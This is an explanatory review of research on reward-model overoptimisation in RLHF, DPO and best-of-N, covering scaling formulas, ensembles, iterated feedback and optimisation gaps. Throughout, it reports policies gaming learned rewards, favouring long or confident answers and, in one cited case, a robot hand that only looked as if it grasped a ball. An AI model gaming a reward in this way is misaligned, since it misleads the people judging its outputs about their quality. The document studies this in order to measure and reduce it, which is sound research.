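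Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies have a smaller b, so their gold reward peaks later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of a fits proxies of every size, and only b varies. The peak is very sensitive to b. For example, with illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 1/2, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Lowering b to 1/3 moves it to 55 nats and raises it by about 80%.

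More comparisons also help, although the researchers found no simple formula for the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

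A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger of these two policies did not exploit the proxy any faster. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. The policy stopped diverging sooner, but its gold reward at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

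Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to answers unlike the proxy's training data, such as unusually long ones. Independent, normally distributed noise alone would not cause a decline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variances, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise, but each extra point of proxy reward would still bring half a point of gold reward on average.

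### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues studied the question of data in September 2026, using much larger models. Their gold model is Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 users' prompts from LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, and sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter reference policy. They then paired these answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt.

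The number of comparisons, M, runs from 600 to 300,000. Each prompt has 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers all 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more varied prompts.

The researchers sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 unseen prompts and ran best-of-N for values of N up to 8,192. At the largest N, the usual formula gives a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gain in gold reward at any N. A developer could not choose N this way, because it requires the gold reward.

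The peak gain grows roughly as the square root of log M. For the 0.6B proxy trained on labels without noise, a linear fit in √log M across ten proxies has an R² of 0.992. The same fit has an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy and 0.972 for the 4B proxy. Linear fits in √M (0.803 for the 0.6B proxy) and M (0.571) are much worse.

Plain log M comes much closer to matching the fit of √log M. Without noise, it reaches 0.990 for the 0.6B proxy, and the difference from √log M is not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, √log M fits significantly better. The researchers also drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, and log M then fitted slightly better for the 0.6B proxy (0.954 against 0.951).

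Such close results are unsurprising, because √log M is almost a linear function of log M over this range. The two diverge noticeably only beyond it. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add about 59% of the gain from going from 600 to 300,000 under √log M, and 74% under log M. Either way, developers need many times more data for each further gain of the same size.

The preference for √log M comes from a theory. Imagine a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes some of these answers admissible, and any given answer is admissible with probability p. This p stands for overlap between prompts. If it is high, an answer that appeared in a comparison for one prompt is often a candidate for another, so the comparison is useful there as well. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy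 within K nats of a reference policy that ignores rewards can gain more on average than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller bound. One bound uses only the divergence. A policy that ignores rewards gives an average answer, and by a standard inequality about averages under two distributions, moving K nats away from that policy improves the reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This limit is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

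The other uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which at most 2pM on average are admissible for a new prompt. The labels give no information about answers that were never compared, so the expected reward of those answers stays at the average. No method can therefore do better than picking the best admissible answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of m normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log m). The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average answer instead.

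For p = 0.01 the ceiling moves as follows.

| Comparisons (M) | Compared answers admissible for a new prompt, at most, on average | KL divergence beyond which data are the limit, in nats | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2.6 | 2.3σ |
| 6,000 | 120 | 4.8 | 3.1σ |
| 60,000 | 1,200 | 7.1 | 3.8σ |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |

Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.8. If the theory is right, developers should let the policy move further when they have more data, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase. Aouad and colleagues show that if labelers compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, some policy achieves a gain that grows at the same rate as the ceiling, so the ceiling is not far too high. The rate is the same with noisy Bradley-Terry labels.

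The experiment supports the shape of this curve better than the mechanism behind it. Nobody measured p, and the fitted lines have a free intercept and slope, so the data do not test the values in the table. Gold rewards for the four prompts examined were somewhat skewed, not normal. More importantly, the theory treats each answer as a separate item that the labels either do or do not carry information about. In the experiment, all the test answers were new, so the proxies could rank them only by features they shared with the training answers. The theory can represent this only through p.

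The theory does not explain overoptimisation either. An ideal proxy would score each answer at its expected reward given the labels, and optimising it harder would make the gold reward level off rather than fall. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured comes from proxies that do not score answers this accurately.

Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. They tested best-of-N and the regularised optimum, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers according to its formula, and found the same growth in both. The result therefore cannot be due to a policy that failed to converge, but the search covers only answers that the reference policy readily writes. They also used no human labels, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

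### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found much the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives: IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They ran each method with seven values of β. In place of a gold model's reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones, so the true reward is known less exactly than in the other experiments.

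As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference, the win rate over the human summaries rose and then dropped. With small values of β, most 6.9B policies did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse, although the one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 1B policies got worse almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N formula.

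The cause is that the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair, compared with the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. The policy can therefore give each of them half the probability, or give each almost none and put nearly all of it on the third answer, which no labeler has seen. RLHF's reward model at least assigns the third answer a score, whereas in DPO that answer's probability depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

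Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a small artificial task that all three methods shift probability onto answers outside the data. They also found that, among models of the same size, a policy's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones barely predicted its win rate, so a developer watching that accuracy would have missed the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as persisting across RLHF, DPO and methods that select among sampled answers.

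### Combining several reward models

If the decline comes from mistakes particular to one reward model, combining several might reduce it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same labels, with different random starting points and data orders. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the main proxies 44 million. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. The last two are practical versions of the pessimism that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analysed.

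With best-of-N, both pessimistic rules prevented any visible decline in gold reward up to N = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With noisy labels, their final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single proxy. Using the plain average of the proxies still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, because one proxy's large overestimate can raise the average.

Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single proxy needed β = 0.2 to avoid the decline, and that stronger penalty lowered the gold reward considerably. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the decline with less compute by using one reward model with three output heads instead of three separate models.

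Combining reward models can only correct mistakes that the models don't share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Even then, the policy learned to exploit some errors that every member made.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors cost. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is that of a single model's error multiplied by

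1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J

Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to a fifth. If ρ = 0.5, averaging five models still leaves 60% of it, and adding more can never bring it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab also bound how far best-of-N can fall short of the best of its N candidates. Their bound is proportional to the square root of this variance and to √log N. At ρ = 0.5, using five models instead of one lowers the bound by 23%, and using a hundred lowers it by only 29%.

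Developers also cannot find an error that all their reward models share by looking for disagreement between the models. If every model overrates confident answers by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if confident answers really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

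### Fresh comparisons

New labels on the policy's latest answers supply outside information of this kind. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold reward should be b · d · log k higher than if a single round covered the same distance. Going from one round to two would add 0.69 bd, going to three would add another 0.41 bd, and going to four another 0.29 bd. The estimate assumes that each round continues from the last policy and that a and b stay the same.

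Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment over four rounds. In each round, the current policy (410 million parameters) answered 1,000 instructions twice, the 7B gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new proxy and then a new policy with PPO. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and turned negative once the policy had diverged by more than about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at large divergences. The gains flattened after three rounds, roughly as the formula suggests, but a small amount of overoptimisation remained in every variant they tested.

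Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since the fourth proxy had four times as many comparisons as the first. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, so newer answers help too. The improvement may look larger than it would be in practice, because the first proxy had only 1,000 comparisons, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000.

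Policies that started each round from the reference policy were the most robust. Those that continued from the previous round's policy often could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better proxy, because they no longer produced a wide enough range of answers. Averaging the proxies from successive rounds helped little for models with 70 million parameters, but at 160 million it worked almost as well as pooling the data.

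### What a gold model cannot show about people

Each of these gold models scores answers consistently, with a single number for each. Human labelers typically agree with one another 60 to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. The experiments simulate this disagreement by reversing labels at random, but random errors average out as the data grow. Random reversals do not capture labelers who systematically prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, or groups who want different things. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and intentions is a further source of overoptimisation, which their design leaves out. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

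The gold model and the proxies are all language models trained on similar text, so they may share mistakes. If they all overrate a certain style, the policy can adopt it without any drop in gold reward, and the result will look like a success even though people would judge the outputs to be worse. This may account for some of the pessimistic ensembles' good results.

A gold model's errors can also distort the results in the other direction. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single judge of quality cannot be distinguished from an error that all the reward models share, so a noisy gold model makes an ensemble appear worse than it is. Two judges with independent errors, such as a program that checks answers and a separately trained model, would solve this.

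Optimisation can produce answers unlike those the gold model was trained on, just as it can for the proxy. In the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge answer. On that prompt the gold reward rises again after its earlier fall and ends at its highest value, although few people would call the answer an improvement. The gold score may therefore peak at a lower or higher divergence than the one at which people would start to find the answers worse.

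## Experiments that measure how close training comes to the optimum

Gold-model experiments measure how far a learned reward departs from a true one. Separate experiments can measure how much of the learned reward a policy gains in training, whether or not that reward is right. They require the reference policy, the reward model, the trained policy and an estimate of the regularised optimum π∗'s score, but no judge of quality.

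### Best-of-N as a yardstick

Experimenters often estimate the optimum by applying best-of-N to the same reference policy and reward model. A trained policy that scores far below this estimate has probably missed some of the available reward.

A well-trained policy need not match best-of-N exactly. By definition, no policy has a higher mean reward minus β times KL divergence than π∗, and that includes best-of-N. It follows that

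mean reward of π∗ ≥ mean reward of best-of-N − β · KL(best-of-N ‖ π_ref)

For N = 16 the divergence is at most 1.8 nats, so at β = 0.05 a perfectly trained policy scores at most 0.09 below best-of-16. If a policy scores lower than that, training did not reach the optimum. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves a similar bound for rewards between 0 and 1 that a program can check. If the training loss compares m answers at a time, all sampled from the reference policy, then a single answer from the trained policy scores below best-of-K (for K below m) by at most β log m plus a multiple of the remaining loss. At β = 0.05 and m = 16, the first term is 0.14.

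With a strong KL penalty, even a policy that reaches the regularised optimum can score well below best-of-N. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 has a mean reward of 0.95 and the regularised optimum at β = 1 has only 0.81, so losing to best-of-4 there is not evidence of poor training. Best-of-N also chooses among N answers to the test prompt, whereas a trained policy must write a good answer in one attempt, often to a prompt it never saw in training. The comparison can also make a policy look closer to the optimum than it is, because best-of-N can return only what the reference policy produces in N tries, and at a small β the optimum may score far above that.

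A softened version aims at π∗ itself. It draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, its mean reward falls short of the optimum's by a fraction of at most M/(M + n), where

M = exp(1/β) / E[exp(r/β)] − 1

and the average is over answers from the reference policy. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25 (with rewards and β both halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale), M is about 17, so 100 samples guarantee at least 85% of the optimum's mean reward. On a 0-to-1 scale at β = 0.05, M can run to hundreds of millions, and no feasible number of samples guarantees anything.

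### Policy training against best-of-N in 2024

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) made the comparison in *Does RLHF Scale?*, using GLM4 models with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on human comparisons and on labels marking whether answers to maths and coding problems were correct. During PPO, the policy generated between 1 and 16 answers to each training prompt. They also tried GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which drops PPO's value model and compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same prompt.

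These are the averages over five benchmarks of maths, science, coding and general knowledge for the 9-billion-parameter policy, which scored 50.7 after training on demonstrations alone:

| Reward model | Answers per training prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The gains from training are small, and quadrupling the number of answers adds little. Using the same reward models to pick the best of N answers from an untrained policy raised scores on the four reasoning benchmarks much more. Hou and colleagues conclude that the policy could be optimised further.

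That is a fair reading, but the experiment doesn't isolate optimisation. N counts candidates per question in best-of-N and training samples per prompt in PPO, so there is no reason to expect equal results at equal N. More importantly, Hou and colleagues compared benchmark scores, not rewards. During PPO, benchmark scores rose quickly and then flattened while the training reward kept climbing, which means the reward model failed to generalise. They leave open whether inaccurate rewards or weak optimisation caused the lag.

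Larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model. With the 32B reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen the same pattern in much smaller models. The 200B policy may have had less to learn from a reward model a sixth of its size. Best-of-N scores for the large policies would help test this, but Hou and colleagues ran their detailed best-of-N tests on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

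### The exact frontier, measured in 2026

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the yardstick with an estimate of the optimum itself. The closed form for π∗ makes this possible without training anything. One samples many answers from the reference policy, gives each a weight proportional to exp(r/β), and takes the weighted average of their rewards. The same numbers also yield the optimum's KL divergence. Repeating the calculation for many values of β traces a frontier, the highest mean reward that any policy can have at each divergence. (Aouad and colleagues used the same reweighting to study data size.)

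The researchers, at Apple, also found an exact expression for the optimum's gain in reward over the reference policy:

β · [KL(π∗ ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π∗)]

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.25 and 0.21 nats, and the mean reward rises by their sum, 0.46, from 0.35 to 0.81.

They applied the method to two tasks. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts, and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. They sampled 10,000 answers to each prompt. They then trained policies with PPO and GRPO against the same reward models, searched extensively over training settings and kept the best run of each.

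Best-of-N, for N up to 10,000, lay on or near the frontier at every divergence. PPO and GRPO were well below it at every divergence they reached and achieved only a fraction of the available gain. This is the most direct evidence that current reinforcement learning stops short of the reward model's optimum, because all the scores come from the reward model being optimised, so its errors can't explain the gap.

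The estimated frontier is less certain at large divergences. With 10,000 samples, the estimated divergence cannot exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and near that limit the estimate depends on the few best answers in the sample. Best-of-N draws on the same kind of sample, so some of its agreement with the estimated frontier at large divergences is automatic. The true frontier may be higher, since π∗ can favour answers too rare to appear in 10,000 samples, and PPO and GRPO would then fall further short of it. The two models are also small by current standards, and a larger network trained for longer might come closer to the frontier.

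Monteiro Paes and colleagues suspect that the algorithms have a structural limitation. One plausible contributor is that training a network on sampled answers also changes it in ways that don't increase the reward, such as making it favor one of several equally good wordings. Each such change adds to the KL divergence, and best-of-N makes none of them.

Comparing algorithms only with each other doesn't show how close they come to the optimum. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) tested a new algorithm against PPO on Reddit summaries and on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The two finished with similar rewards and similar trade-offs between reward and divergence, even though the new algorithm ran with settings tuned for PPO. But on Reddit summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that rewards well above PPO's were attainable. A better objective doesn't guarantee a better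 policy either. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that maximising win rate is the theoretical ideal when preferences are the only data, but acknowledges that optimisation difficulties can make it do worse in practice.

Reinforcement learning with rewards checked by programs also shows signs of incomplete optimisation. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) starts from the observation that best-of-N at large N gives worse results after such training than before it. If training and selection use the same reward, this would not happen at either the regularised or the unconstrained optimum. Both shift probability towards higher-scoring answers on every prompt, so the best of N samples can only improve, whatever N is. A drop therefore means that training made good answers rarer on some prompts. To fix this, the paper trains directly for the reward of the best of k samples, and it reports that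 this works on coding tasks.

### Does the policy rank answers as the optimum would?

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, looked at individual pairs from preference datasets. Under Bradley-Terry, one can rewrite a perfectly trained policy's odds between two answers in terms of α, the share of raters who prefer y_w to y_l:

π∗(y_w|x) / π∗(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

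This holds for RLHF and DPO alike, and it contains no reward model, only things one can measure.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, but the reference policy is 100 times less likely to produce the preferred answer. The odds that a rater prefers it are 1.5 to 1, so at β = 0.1 perfect training multiplies the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.58, and the perfectly trained policy still gives the preferred answer the lower probability. The preferred answer would become the more likely one if 62% of raters favoured it, or if β were 0.05, which would raise the factor to about 3,300.

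Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs in which a policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability its ranking accuracy. They calculated what it would be under perfect training, for a range of β, and compared that with four released models on the AlpacaFarm validation data:

| Model | Observed | Idealised: lowest | Idealised: median | Idealised: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
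| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

Long answers have low probabilities because each token multiplies the probability by a factor below 1, and raters tend to prefer the longer answer. Adjusting for length raises the observed figures to 53 or 54%, still well below the idealised medians, which are between 73% and 98%.

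These gaps overstate the failure of optimisation. The formula describes a policy trained perfectly on these pairs, but the developers trained the models on other data. The formula also requires the true share α. When only a few people rate a pair and happen to agree, the estimate of α is 100%, and the formula then implies that the optimal policy would reverse almost any ranking.

The researchers' own training runs are better evidence because they checked the pairs the model had trained on. They ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the Pythia run, when held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen until then mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

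The DPO loss explains how this can happen. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer by a log-ratio of c, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). Every pair starts at log 2, or 0.69. For the answer that is 100 times less likely, c is 4.6, and at β = 0.1 the loss has to reach 0.49. The log-probabilities of two answers of several hundred tokens can easily differ by 50 nats, which requires a loss of 0.007. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs DPO had trouble correcting were much longer than the easy ones. If raters were nearly split on some of these pairs, those would stay uncorrected even at the optimum, so the 10% figure does not directly measure the distance from π∗.

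Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, because a model could be excellent at telling preferred answers from rejected ones and still write badly. They tracked the Pythia model's ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO, with GPT-4 judging the win rate on 500 answers. The two rose together until the model's parameters had moved far enough from their starting values. After that, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. They saw the same pattern with a variant of DPO that scaled the reference policy's influence up or down. The two measures moved together when that influence was strong.

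### Reward models that are accurate but teach slowly

A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be hard to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores for one policy's answers to a prompt.

Imagine a policy that writes two ordinary answers, truly worth 0.4 and 0.6, about half the time each. Once in 10,000 tries it writes a superb answer worth 1. Compare two reward models:

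| | Ordinary answer (0.4) | Better ordinary answer (0.6) | Superb answer (1) | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |
| Inaccurate model | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The accurate model has the better optimum. At β = 0.05, π∗ gives the superb answer two times in three, for a mean true reward of 0.84, while the inaccurate model's optimum almost always gives the better ordinary answer, for a mean of 0.60. But in a policy with one adjustable number per answer, the gradient for each answer is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. For the better ordinary answer, this gradient is 0.15 with the inaccurate model and 0.0025 with the accurate one. For the superb answer, which is rare, it is only 0.00005 with the accurate model. Training with the accurate model therefore hardly changes the policy for a long while, and during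 that time the inaccurate model produces the larger improvement in true reward.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the mean reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. The proof shows that low variance keeps the higher derivatives small as well as the gradient, which prevents a small gradient from growing quickly. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, and that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. These last two results assume a policy with one adjustable number per answer, and all the results assume exact gradients, which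 nobody can compute for a language model.

To test this on real networks, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on demonstrations and used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. All had the same overall scale. They then trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

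The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models even did better than ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain in true reward, and an average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are imprecise because they come from so few reward models, and the squeezed model contributes a lot to the negative one. With a KL penalty, squeezing the scores can also move the optimum closer to the reference policy, which may explain part of the slow rise.

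High reward variance does not make up for inaccuracy. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the learned reward models than with ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. A second experiment compared four public reward models. The one with the highest variance on every starting policy produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. The best of the four models depended on the starting policy.

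Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. The same reward model can therefore work very well with best-of-N and poorly with PPO. This might explain some of the lag that Hou and colleagues observed, but probably not all of it, because they divided each prompt's rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards, which enlarges small differences.

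### Why online training beats offline fitting

DPO is an offline method because it fits the policy to a fixed set of comparisons. In online methods, the policy writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. Online training usually does better when the two are tested against each other. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, since in theory the choice shouldn't matter.

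A reward model's judgments contain no information about people beyond the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline fitting and RLHF end at the same policy if training is exact, the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, and the policy's network can represent the best-fitting policy exactly. Offline fitting picks the policy whose implied reward makes the comparisons most probable, whereas RLHF first picks the reward that makes them most probable and then finds the policy that implies it. The equivalence holds regardless of the amount of data or its coverage.

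In practice the difference was large. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, comparisons, loss and settings for online and offline training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top and bottom ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training from the demonstration-trained model beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, and the lead stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved the finished offline policy without new human labels, so offline DPO had evidently not learned everything it could from the comparisons.

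They went through five explanations and found none of them sufficient:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are more informative | The reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons |
| Offline methods fail to stay near the reference policy | Adding a KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap, and in these experiments both routes used the same regulariser |
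| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | The optimiser was the same, and nearly tripling the prompts with reward-model labels barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the offline policy when all comparisons came from a single model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They do, but they also do better on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

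The explanation they favour is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, they can learn the judge from a limited set of comparisons more accurately than they can learn the writer. Reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple judge, whereas offline fitting searches all policies. Judging seems simple for summarisation. A reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well at best-of-N as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

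The hypothesis also implies that online training should lose its advantage where writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When summaries were two words long, a round of online training improved the offline policy's win rate by about one point at most. The other case used ROUGE-L as the reward. This metric roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the answer in the right order. A judge would have to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training gave no improvement there. The policy had not hit a ceiling, since another pass of offline DPO still gave a small improvement.

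Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and that alone should make offline methods do well. With ROUGE-L, a learned reward model doesn't have access to the reference summaries of new posts, and a poor reward model would make online training useless however complex the task is. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others.

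*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the term a different definition that one can measure directly. There, the generation-verification gap is the gain in true quality from sampling two answers and keeping the one a judge prefers. Let the reward of an answer be its average chance of winning, by the judge's reckoning, against another answer from the current policy. The gap is then exactly twice the covariance between true quality and reward. For a large β, the regularised optimum improves true quality by approximately that covariance divided by β, or

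gap / (2β)

If keeping the better of two answers adds 0.1 to true quality, an ideal update with β = 5 adds about 0.01. Whenever the first gain is positive, a small enough ideal update is guaranteed to improve true quality, but only when it starts from the current policy.

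## Human comparisons of tuned models with their demonstrations

A tuned model can surpass its demonstrators without writing anything beyond their abilities, because their answers vary in quality and selection keeps the good ones. If the quality of their answers to a prompt is normally distributed, and a model trained on those answers reproduces that distribution exactly, the best of 16 samples from the model will average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Demonstrators reach that level about one time in 26. The KL divergence of the best-of-16 distribution from the original model is at most log 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats.

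| Answers sampled (N) | Average gain, in standard deviations | KL divergence at most, in nats | Chance of beating a fresh demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 98% |

The last column is N/(N + 1) because the N samples and one new demonstration all come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. A policy trained to the regularised optimum would do slightly better, gaining 1.92 standard deviations at 1.84 nats.

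These figures assume that selection always finds the best answer and that imitation loses no quality. If the reward model's scores correlate with true quality at 0.5, and both are normally distributed, the gain from best-of-16 halves to 0.88 standard deviations. If imitation has also lowered the mean by half a standard deviation, the net gain is 0.38. With the same loss and a correlation of 0.25, the selected answers are slightly worse on average than the demonstrations.

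The spread in quality also has to be among answers to the same prompt. If quality varies only because some prompts are harder than others, there are no better answers to select. The calculation uses the average demonstration as its benchmark, so the best demonstrator may still be better than the tuned model.

The tests below date from 2017 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. These tests are better evidence of how tuned models surpass their demonstrations than of how often they do so now.

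### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used no demonstrations and trained policies from random behaviour in eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and marked the better clip. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices while the policy trained against it.

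On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train a policy that came close to one trained on the true reward, and human labels were usually only slightly less effective than simulated ones. The Atari results were mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human comparisons did better than one trained the same way on the true score, because labelers rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

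The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. It's hard to see how a person would demonstrate a backflip for such a body, but anyone can recognise one. These experiments had no demonstrators to surpass, so they show only that people can train behaviour they can judge but not perform.

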